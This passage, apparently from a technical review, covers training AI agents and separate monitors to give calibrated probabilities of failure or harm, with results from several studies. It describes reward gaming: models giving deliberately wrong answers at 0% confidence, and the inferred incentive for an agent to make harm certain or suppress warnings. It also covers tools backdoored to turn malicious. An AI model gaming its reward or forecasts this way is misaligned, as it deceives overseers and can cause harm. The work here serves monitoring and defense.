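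A simpler option, which works with any model, is to keep one slope and fit a separate intercept for each tool. A raw score of 0.10 could then be converted to different probabilities for a web search and a payment. But if an operator has only 20 labelled harms to divide among a shell, a browser and a payment service, each intercept is fitted to about seven harms, and the odds are uncertain by a factor of about two. Pulling the three intercepts towards a common value would reduce that uncertainty but understate the differences between the tools.

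## The case for rewarding accurate probabilities during training

Rescaling can't improve the order of a model's scores, so researchers who favour calibration rewards want to train the model itself to give better scores. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and each update makes high-reward outputs more likely.

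The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a probability *q* that its answer is right, the reward is the same whether *q* is 10% or 99%, so it does not encourage an accurate *q*. A wild guess also receives more reward on average than an admission of ignorance. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards the model stated a confidence above 90% for almost every answer, although only 63% were right. The AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, so rescaling the confidences could not have made them useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

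### Putting the probability into the reward

Damani and colleagues' alternative is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a probability *q* that it is right. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.01 at 10%.

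Let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right. Subtracting the expected Brier score, derived earlier, from the expected correctness *p* gives an expected reward of

*p* − (*q*−*p*)² − *p*(1−*p*) = *p*² − (*q*−*p*)².

For any answer, a model gets the highest expected reward by setting its stated probability *q* equal to *p*, the chance that the answer is right. Its expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

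The correctness term is essential. Without it, a model that reports its true probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of −*p*(1−*p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. Nonsense labelled "0%" therefore gets a higher reward (0) than a good attempt with a 70% chance of being right (−0.21 on average). When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, its calibration became perfect and its accuracy fell to zero.

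A logarithmic penalty can cause the same trouble even with the correctness term. The reward is then *c* plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, and an honest model expects

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1−*p*) ln(1−*p*).

At *p* = 0.5 the expected reward is −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer labelled "0%" earns a higher reward. The same is true for every question on which the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

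The log penalty fails because it has no upper limit. At a stated probability *q*, the log penalty for a right answer is larger than the penalty for a wrong answer by ln((1−*q*)/*q*). This gap grows without bound as *q* approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it. With the Brier penalty, the gap is 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds the bonus of 1.

Damani and colleagues tested the Brier and log penalties on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or could give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34% of the time, while the one trained with the log penalty gave invalid answers in nearly every round. On HotpotQA, however, the log-trained model kept trying to answer and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, which uses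 the Brier penalty.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found models giving up on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Reward | Giving up pays if the best answer's chance is below | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
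|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 20.3% |

The drops in accuracy match the theory's predictions. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the model's chance of being correct is usually below 50%. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier penalty and the combined log reward each reduced accuracy to almost zero.

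Reducing the log penalty to about a fifth of its original weight prevented the collapse. The reward with this smaller penalty is safe only for probabilities above 1/203, so Tan and colleagues suggest clipping stated values to between 1/203 and 202/203. A floor of about 0.5% would be acceptable for harm probabilities when the threshold is 5%, but useless for the $100,000 payment discussed earlier, where the threshold is 0.05%.

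Tan and colleagues also describe all the rewards that give no incentive to fail on purpose. Let *f*(*q*) be the reward for a right answer stated with probability *q*, and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one. The conditions are that *f*′(*q*)/(*q*−1) and *g*′(*q*)/*q* are equal and never positive, and that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when both are stated near 0%. For RLCR, both ratios equal −2.

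Many other rewards meet the conditions, and they differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence compared with underconfidence. In theory, every reward that meets the strict form of the conditions has the same best *q*. But models trained with rewards that penalise overconfidence less heavily usually became more overconfident, presumably because training stops before reaching the optimum. An operator might want to choose a reward that gives more weight to missed harm, but this creates other problems.

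### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't reliably answer some of them. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. In both training and testing, the outcome being predicted was whether the model's answer was right.

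| Training reward | Test questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Correctness only | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The rise in AUROC is the strongest argument for training, because rescaling the same stated confidences could not have produced it. On HotpotQA, the trained forecasts have a lower Brier score than the roughly 0.235 that a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy would get, so they contain some information about individual answers. The ranking held up well on unfamiliar questions, but an error of 21 percentage points is large.

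Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

A simpler method, averaging the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers, had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. Its ECE was 0.36, but rescaling can correct that kind of error. On the six other datasets its AUROC was 0.60, so RLCR ranked answers better only on unfamiliar questions.

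A separate comparison found that RLCR reduced the ECE by a smaller proportion and lowered accuracy more. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same base model on the same collection of problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, some of them harder. RLCR cut the ECE from 0.40 to 0.22, but accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.8%. With a Llama model, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%.

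In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. The reward falls if this differs from its confidence in a correct answer, or if the model was confident in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, this method lowered the ECE to 0.18 and brought accuracy back to 56.5%.

### Forecasting events the model cannot influence

Questions about future events are closer to harm forecasts, because nobody can look up the answer when the model states its probability *q*. The model gives only a probability, so the reward needs no correctness term. The reward is −(*q* − *y*)², where *y* = 1 if the event happens and *y* = 0 otherwise. The model can't gain by failing on purpose, because it has no control over *y*.

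In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 100,000 automatically generated ones. They gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date. The questions came in chronological order, and each appeared only once because repeating them would have taught the model the outcomes.

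Training lowered the Brier score on 1,265 later questions from 0.215 to 0.190 and the ECE from 0.089 to 0.062, with seven forecasts combined for each question. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, had a Brier score of 0.202 and an ECE of 0.093. Market prices were still clearly better, at 0.151 and 0.043.

The training algorithm mattered as much as the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several outputs for the same question and compares each output's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With this division, 39.3% of Turtel and colleagues' forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme, but the model produced some gibberish until the researchers added penalties for it.

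Dividing by the standard deviation can bias the forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10% and the model samples two forecasts, 5% and 15%. If the event doesn't happen, the 5% forecast gets a reward 0.02 higher. If it does happen, the 15% forecast gets a reward 0.18 higher. The event fails to happen nine times as often as it happens, so the downward and upward pushes cancel on average, as they should when the forecasts centre on the true chance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pushes the same size, but the downward pushes are still nine times as frequent, so the forecasts move towards zero.

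*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified this bias in models trained with GRPO to predict chance outcomes. These models became highly overconfident, while PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the standard deviation of rewards, produced well-calibrated models from the same reward. For a harm with a 2% chance, the downward pushes on the predicted probability would outweigh the upward ones by 49 to one. A team that trained a harm forecaster with GRPO's standard settings could therefore get one that predicts 0% for everything, even though its reward is a proper scoring rule.

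Outcomes also take time to arrive. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents search the web and forecast events due the next day. The system stored each trajectory, looked up the outcome a day later, then computed the reward and updated the model. Over eight days of training with 500 questions a day, accuracy, Brier score and ECE generally improved for three small models. Some of the gain may have come from learning to look up odds on prediction markets, which the agents could visit.

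Han and colleagues discarded the questions whose outcomes were not available on schedule, about 36% of the total. Doing the same when training harm forecasts could be dangerous. A file deletion is labelled "harmless" if nobody complains within the stated period, but a complaint may take longer to reach the training data than a routine all-clear. Discarding late cases would then remove a larger share of the harmful cases than of the harmless ones and make the trained forecasts too low.

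### An agent that forecasts its own attempts

An agent has to forecast repeatedly, and its own later actions affect the outcome. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026, Ashutosh Hathidara trained the confidence that agents state at each step to match the outcome of the whole attempt. All the results concern task success.

GRPO's groups supply the labels at no extra cost. In live training, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B makes six attempts at each task. If an attempt succeeds, all its steps get the label *Y* = 1, and if it fails they all get *Y* = 0. The reward *r* for a step is 1 − (*q* − *Y*)², plus a small bonus for writing the number in the right format and another that keeps the stated values from bunching. The update for each step is proportional to

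(*Y* − group average of *Y*) + (*r* − group average of *r*).

The first bracket rewards success, and the second rewards accurate forecasts. The formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

Hathidara first trained on recorded attempts in three environments: ALFWorld (the simulated household), TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows how well different scores ranked steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones.

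| AUROC for task success | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Low token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Low token entropy, trained | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| Step number and output length, trained | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Training improved how well the stated confidence predicted success. After training, the tenth of steps with the highest stated confidence came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as steps overall.

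But the untrained model already had a useful signal in its token entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next words. Low entropy predicted success better than the trained confidence did in ALFWorld, and nearly as well in WebShop. Training then made the model much more certain of its word choices everywhere, including on steps that led to failure, which spoiled the signal. An operator who trains a model to state its confidence should therefore expect to lose the entropy signal, which needed no training.

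Step number and output length did even better in two environments, because failed attempts tend to run longer. After Hathidara controlled for both, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while untrained confidence fell to about chance. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successes.

The form of the reward made little difference to ranking. On WebShop, Hathidara compared the Brier reward with logarithmic, spherical (another proper rule), absolute-difference, ranking and decision-based rewards. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.820 to 0.882 with overlapping uncertainty, compared with 0.559 for the task reward alone. Despite its good AUROC, the absolute-difference reward is still unsafe for training harm probabilities because it favours "0%" for every rare event. The algorithm again mattered more than the form of the reward. With the same reward, RLOO reached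 AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.876 in two runs, GRPO reached 0.613 and 0.676, and PPO failed to learn the format.

### Learning the base rate and recognising hard tasks

Hathidara then trained the ALFWorld agent on its own live attempts, with four versions of the Brier reward. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agent still completed roughly 20% of its tasks.

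Almost all of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts last longer, so only about 5% of steps belong to successful ones. The untrained agent's average stated confidence was 47.5%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast at the base rate would have a Brier score of about 0.044 to 0.054, the same range the trained agents reached. The Brier score over all steps is therefore no evidence that the trained forecasts beat a constant one. Platt scaling could also have corrected the average without training the agent.

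The bonus against bunching caused part of the remaining error. In two of the four versions, the bonus is 0.4*q*(1−*q*), which is highest at *q* = 50%. Adding it to the expected Brier reward moves the best forecast from *p* to (*p* + 0.2)/1.4. An agent certain to fail should therefore report 14%, and the average confidence in these two versions was about 16%. In a harm forecaster, the same bonus would raise the best forecast for a true 2% risk to 16%, well above a 5% threshold.

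The first three steps give better evidence of real foresight, because the step number barely helps predict the outcome there. Training raised the AUROC on these steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, while a control trained only to write the number in the right format reached 0.708. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The Brier score fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with about 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant prediction.

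To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara separated its ability to recognise which tasks it tends to fail from its ability to recognise which of several attempts at the same task is going wrong. The ALFWorld agent became better at recognising hard tasks, and recognised them earlier. Its AUROC before it saw the result of its first action rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. It did not measurably improve at telling failing attempts from succeeding ones at the same task, and none of the four versions met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance for this ability.

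The result was more hopeful in TextWorld, where the AUROC within the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, though the gain disappeared over the full attempt. The trained agent also stated a readable number slightly more often, so it is unclear how much of the early gain came from better foresight. Live training in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent almost never succeeded.

An agent with the first ability might learn that clearing disk space is riskier than searching documentation, which helps an operator decide which jobs to supervise. Stopping the right command requires the second ability, because the agent has to notice, for example, that a particular folder holds the only copy of the accounts.

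### Numbers that the model rarely says

Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models gave wrong answers the same few high confidences as right ones.

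Suppose the model chooses value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*. If *uᵢ* is the expected reward for that value and *J* the average over all values, the training signal for value *i* is

π*ᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*).

A value that appears in one of every thousand answers gets a thousandth of the push that its advantage would justify. If one value makes up a share 1 − ε of the answers, the total push on all values is at most 2ε. A model that almost always outputs "95%" will therefore keep doing so for a long time, even when the reward favours another value.

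In an RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its confidence scores among a few values it used often until the average was about right. On a benchmark where its success rate was 39.1% lower, its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. The model produces 50 answers to each question. The target confidence for an answer is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers then pick an equal number of examples for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence from all of these examples, but learns the reasoning only from those with right answers.

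Using CalibSFT before reinforcement learning improved average AUROC, Brier score and ECE for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With RLCR, ECE fell from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on other subjects. CalibSFT alone ranked answers on other subjects worse than the original model did, with an AUROC of 61.2% compared with 65.7%.

Nearly all harm forecasts would be at the opposite extreme, at or near zero, and the remedy would need to change. If a command does harm in one of 50 replays, the targets are 1% for the harmless replays and 51% for the harmful one, which average to the correct 2%. Picking equal numbers of harmless and harmful replays would raise the average target to 26%. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that picking equal numbers of right and wrong answers did little damage to calibration on their questions, but right answers there are far more common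 than harmful commands should be.

### From task success to harm

The mathematics of the Brier reward stays the same if we predict harm instead of success, so that *Y* = 1 if the attempt does damage, but the amount of information in each group changes a great deal. If 2% of attempts are harmful, 89% of groups of six contain no harmful attempts. The agent can't learn from such a group how harmful attempts differ from harmless ones, and training on it only pushes every stated probability towards zero. Only the remaining 11% of groups push any probabilities up.

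Hathidara's live training used 2,880 attempts at tasks that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. About 58 of those attempts would be harmful if the rate of harm were 2%, but probably none would be if it were one in 10,000. A team could choose tasks that often lead to harm, but the forecasts would then be too high in ordinary use and would need a new intercept, much as the NEXUS monitor's would.

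The Brier reward also penalizes errors about rare events very little. If the true chance of harm is 2%, stating 0.1% instead lowers the agent's expected reward by only 0.00036, while the task reward can be as high as 1. With the log score, the reduction is 0.041, more than 100 times as large. This would keep the task reward from outweighing the incentive to forecast accurately. But the log score also amplifies the random variation from rare harms by almost as much, so it doesn't remove the need for data.

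A more troubling difference follows from the agent's control over its actions. The expected reward for a harm forecast is

1 − Var(*Y*) − (*q* − *p*)², where Var(*Y*) = *p*(1−*p*).

A Polymarket forecaster can improve only the last term, but an agent can also reduce the variance by making the outcome more predictable. If its plan has a 60% chance of doing harm, an honest forecast earns 0.76. The agent could earn 1 by dropping the plan and forecasting 0%, or by making the harm certain and forecasting 100%. This is an inference from the formula. None of these studies tested it with harm, although the models that deliberately gave wrong answers with 0% confidence were exploiting the variance term.

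For rare harms, the incentive to make outcomes certain mostly favors safety, because below 50% the nearest certainty is no harm. But an agent could reach that certainty by doing nothing useful. A large enough penalty for harm removes the incentive to make harm certain. If each harm reduces the reward by κ, an honest forecaster's expected reward is −κ*p* − *p*(1−*p*) plus a constant, where *p* is the probability of harm. When κ is at least 1, lowering *p* always increases this reward. When κ is 0.2, an agent facing a 70% chance of harm would still do better by making the harm certain than by leaving the probability at 70%. The penalty is the counterpart of the correctness bonus in RLCR, and this argument again assumes that no other reward favors the harmful action.

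Another option is to apply the calibration reward only to the words that state the probability, so that it can't directly reinforce the choice of action. Damani and colleagues tried this on question answering, starting from a model already trained for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, far below the 0.69 from training correctness and calibration together. Restricting the reward in this way may therefore lose much of the improvement in ranking that justified the training.

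A separate forecaster takes no actions that it could manipulate, but its forecasts can still change the outcome if they trigger a block. Suppose the system stops every call rated above 5% and records the stopped calls as harmless. Each correct warning would then lower the forecaster's reward, and further training would teach it to stop giving such warnings. As in evaluation, the outcomes have to come from calls that ran, or from copies of the environment in which a harmful call can run without hurting anyone.

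## The case for a separate predictor trained on labelled trajectories

Instead of relying on the agent's own estimates, an operator can label past trajectories with their outcomes and train a second model to estimate the chance of harm from a partial trajectory. The agent's reward then doesn't depend on the forecast, so training gives the agent no incentive to make its outcomes easier to predict. The operator can also test the predictor on old trajectories before relying on it, and replace it without retraining the agent.

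One predictor can serve many agents. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts task success so that developers can stop long evaluations early. It trains one pair of predictors per benchmark and applies the pair to agents that contributed no training data.

A harm predictor needs trajectories labelled with whether harm followed, and those labels are hard to get. Most published systems learn from a substitute, such as task failure, a judge model's verdict on a text, or an annotator's opinion.

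### From trajectories to probabilities

A prefix is a trajectory cut off after some step, so a run of 30 steps yields 30 prefixes. Each prefix gets the label 1 if harm follows within the stated period and 0 otherwise. The predictor takes the prefix, including the action the agent proposes next, and outputs a probability of harm, *q*. Training minimises the average log loss over the prefixes. Because the log loss is a proper scoring rule, the best *q* for a group of prefixes that the predictor can't tell apart is the share of them that led to harm.

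*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this recipe to task failure. They label each prefix of a run by whether the run ends in failure within a chosen number of further steps. A small recurrent network updates its risk estimate after each step, without calling a language model. They train on 70% of the trajectories and use 10% each for setting alarm thresholds, choosing the best version of the network, and testing. With thresholds aimed at false alarms in 10% of successful runs, the network caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. An untrained judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked the prefixes no better than a simple anomaly detector. These results measure ranking and alarms, so they don't show whether failure follows 20% of the time when the network estimates a 20% risk.

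An early prefix of a failed run gets the label "failure" even if the agent hasn't yet made a mistake. This is right for estimating a probability, because successful runs contain similar prefixes with the opposite label, and the average over both is the risk at that point. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead uses the first critical error that the agent never corrects to separate early prefixes that are still valid from those already on a path to failure. These labels are cleaner, but a predictor trained on them estimates whether something has already gone wrong, and an operator who wants to stop a harmful command needs to know the risk before then.

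Some ordinary training choices distort the probabilities. *PrefixGuard* averages the loss within each run so that long runs don't dominate. Suppose half the runs that reach some situation are harmless and last 10 steps, and the other half are harmful and last 50. The true risk there is 50%, but each prefix from a harmful run has a fifth of the weight of one from a harmless run, so the best-fitting prediction is about 17%.

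Balancing the classes causes a larger error. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which predicts failures in multi-agent systems, trains on equal numbers of prefixes from successful and failed runs. If 2% of prefixes lead to harm in ordinary use, balancing multiplies the odds of harm in the training data by 49. A predicted 50% then corresponds to an actual probability of 2%, and a predicted 90% to about 16%. Subtracting ln 49 from the predicted log-odds corrects this if the sampling depended only on the outcome. But *Dream2Discern* balances the classes separately for prefixes that end at different steps, so the right correction could differ from step to step.

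The operator should therefore recalibrate the finished predictor on data it wasn't trained on, as the NEXUS monitor does with its 60 held-back plans, and those data have to come from tasks that weren't used in training. Twenty harmful runs of 50 steps give 1,000 prefixes with the label "harm" but only 20 harms, and neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical. A random split would put some of a run's prefixes in the training set and others in the test set, and the predictor could do well by recognising the run. *EarlyEval* avoids this by splitting the data by task, which keeps all prefixes of a trajectory on the same side, and reserves the held-out part for calibration.

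### ProbGuard's probabilistic labels

A log normally contains only one continuation of each prefix, so the label is 0 or 1 even when the true risk is 30%. ProbGuard, the text monitor that Huang and colleagues built, is the clearest example of training on a probability instead. It works as follows:

1. A language model begins to answer a prompt and stops after a few tokens (5 to 15 in training).
2. From that point, the model writes 16 random continuations of up to 512 tokens each.
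3. CalibEval, a judge model trained for this purpose, marks each full answer safe (0) or unsafe (1).
4. The share marked unsafe becomes the target *C*. If 4 of the 16 answers are unsafe, *C* is 25%.
5. ProbGuard reads the prompt and, for each token position so far, the 50 likeliest tokens with their probabilities. It outputs *q*, and training minimises −[*C* ln *q* + (1−*C*) ln(1−*q*)].

This loss equals the average log loss over 16 separate yes-or-no labels, so using the fraction makes each prefix's label less noisy but doesn't change what the predictor should output. An operator with a budget of 16,000 continuations could instead take one from each of 16,000 prefixes, which would cover more situations without changing the best prediction. Repeated sampling is more useful for testing, because it lets the operator compare the predicted risk for a single prefix with an observed frequency.

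Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard's predictions after the first ten tokens of each answer, using three language models and three sets of prompts. Its Brier score averaged 0.029, against 0.142 for the best of 13 alternatives, a version of Qwen3Guard that checks answers as they are generated. Its ECE averaged 0.037, against 0.131. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and prompt set, and the lowest ECE in eight.

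The predictor's training target seems to matter more than the detail of its input. When the researchers trained it on the chosen tokens alone, without the other candidates' probabilities, its Brier score on one prompt set with Qwen3-8B was 0.0159, against 0.0141 with them. The best alternative scored 0.115. Most of the alternatives were built to classify text and had not been trained on these targets. A fairer test would have recalibrated them first.

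These Brier scores are also lower than they would be against the outcomes of single runs, because the target is the average of 16 runs. Even a perfect forecast of a true risk *p* has an expected score of *p*(1−*p*) against a single outcome, and averaging 16 runs makes that 16 times smaller. For a 50% risk, a perfect forecast would score 0.25 against single outcomes and 0.016 against the average.

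ProbGuard predicts unsafe text, not harm from actions, and its training prompts were all harmful. To use the method for an agent, an operator would have to copy the whole environment at some step, let the agent continue in 16 separate copies, and count how many runs cause harm. This is feasible for a file system but much harder for an email account used to correspond with real people.

### When harm is rare

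Sixteen continuations are too few to measure a small risk at any one state. If the true risk is 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in 16 continuations is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Of 1,000 such states, about 851 would get the label 0%, 138 would get 6.25%, and 11 would get a higher label. None could get the correct label of 1%, because every label is a multiple of 1/16.

The average is still unbiased. The 1,000 states would produce about 160 harmful runs out of 16,000, or 1%. A predictor that treats the states alike will learn that figure, but one flexible enough to memorise them will learn the noise. Huang and colleagues compared labels from 16 samples with labels from 128 and found a typical difference of 7 percentage points, which exceeds the 5% threshold in the 1,000-call example.

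At a risk of one in 10,000, averaging no longer helps much, since 16,000 runs would contain one or two harms. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling for such cases. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and correct for having done so. Each harmful answer counts by the ratio

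(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe model).

Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500, and each is 2,000 times more likely to come from that version than from the original. The original's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original would turn up no harmful ones 95% of the time. The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce everything the original can, and in Angell and colleagues' tests it matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

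They also show that a single sample can miss much of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. Over 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a predictor can't safely rely on similar prompts having similar risks.

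These results also concern text. The formula carries over to agents, because tool results come from the same environment under both versions and their probabilities cancel in the ratio. But the ratio is a product over every token the agent writes, so over a long trajectory a few runs with huge weights could dominate the estimate. The choice of unsafe version is also a problem, because a vector that makes a model comply with harmful requests may not make it misread a folder name more often. If it doesn't, such accidents would stay rare in the sample, and most estimates would be too low.

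### How a judge's false alarms become risk

If a judge flags a share *s* of harmful cases and a share *f* of harmless ones, and the true rate of harm is *p*, the rate in the labels will be

*a* = *sp* + *f*(1−*p*).

When harm is rare, most of the answers a judge labels unsafe are false positives. Huang and colleagues tested several judges against one dataset's own annotations. GPT-5 flagged 99.6% of the unsafe answers but also 41.4% of the safe ones, so if 2% of answers were unsafe, it would label about 43% unsafe. CalibEval flagged 94.4% of the unsafe answers and 5.8% of the safe ones, and would label about 8% unsafe. Even if no answers were unsafe, CalibEval's labels would average 5.8%, and an operator with a 5% threshold would stop everything.

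Some of GPT-5's false alarms may reflect a stricter definition of "unsafe" than the annotators used. They are still errors for an operator who wants labels to follow the annotators' definition.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For CalibEval, (0.0757 − 0.058) / (0.944 − 0.058) recovers the 2%. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. A false-alarm rate of 5.8% measured on 500 safe answers is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. If the real figure were 3.8%, the corrected rate would be 4.2%, and if it were 7.8%, the corrected rate would be negative. The false-alarm rate may also be quite different on the operator's own data.

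The correction works only for averages, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads one kind of harmless answer, it may flag all 16 continuations of a prefix, and the predictor learns a risk of 100% for that kind of answer. Testing against labels from the same judge won't reveal the error. ProbGuard's good calibration scores could hide such errors, since CalibEval produced both the training and test targets. For agents, a program can sometimes replace the judge by checking whether a file has disappeared or money has left an account. For the remaining cases, the operator needs a sample of labels that people have checked carefully.

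### Risk scores for agents' actions

Some predictors score actions. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fits a small recurrent model that checks each proposed action before it runs. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to summarise what is likely to happen next and then give a verdict. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that behave normally until a call meets a hidden condition, then turn malicious. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) trains simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the agent's internal activations from just before it calls a tool.

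| Study | What the label records | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *DreamGuard* | The first step that would cause a concrete hazard if it ran | Intervened in 96.3% of unsafe and 3.7% of safe trajectories on its training benchmark's test set |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-5.5's verdict on a simulated trajectory | Attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time, against 39.7% with no guard |
| Yan and colleagues | Whether a call meets a condition the researchers built in | Accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of normal ones |
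| Tatsat and Shater | A risk tier assigned by keywords | Found the right tier for 90.3% of calls by GPT-OSS 20B |

All four measure classification performance or the success of attacks. None reports how well its probabilities match observed frequencies, and some of the scores cannot be interpreted as probabilities of harm.

*DreamGuard* trains one of its two outputs on a target that shrinks with distance from the hazard. The target is 1 at one step before the hazard, 0.51 at two steps, 0.26 at three, and 0 any earlier. By contrast, a label for "harm within three steps" would be 1 at all three steps. The system then smooths the output's scores and combines them with the immediate-hazard score using a formula that treats overlapping evidence as independent. With equal weights of 1, three signals at 10% would combine to 27%, even if all three came from the same observation. This is a reasonable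 way to build an early alarm, but the step that the researchers call calibration doesn't turn the score into a probability. It sets thresholds from safe trajectories to limit false alarms.

The labelling was fairly careful. Where a benchmark had no step labels, GPT-5.1 proposed them and two people reviewed them. The reviewers chose exactly the same first hazardous step in 80% to 88% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

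Xiong and colleagues trained their guard on 75,180 prefixes from simulated runs, in which a model invented the tool results. GPT-5.5 labelled the prefixes "safe", "unsafe" or "potentially unsafe", and 55% fell into the last two groups. The guard is rewarded for giving the right label in the right format. As with right-or-wrong rewards for question answering, the best policy is to name the most likely label, which for a 2% risk is always "safe". The forecasts seem useful for verdicts. Across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time without the forecasting task in training, 7.2% with it, and 5.2% when the guard was given a summary of what actually happened next.

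Yan and colleagues come closest to a usable probability. They fine-tune a language model with log loss on the labels "low risk" and "high risk", then compute the probability of "high risk" when only those two labels are considered. In one example, a document tool answers normally once and then returns two inconsistent checksums. The agent next proposes to export a shared document with change tracking off, and the model rates the call at 0.562, which is enough to reject it. They don't examine whether about 56% of such calls are malicious. They use "calibration" to mean choosing the threshold that gives the best mix of errors on the training data. If 2% of calls in ordinary use were malicious, only 28% of rejections would be correct at the error rates in the table.

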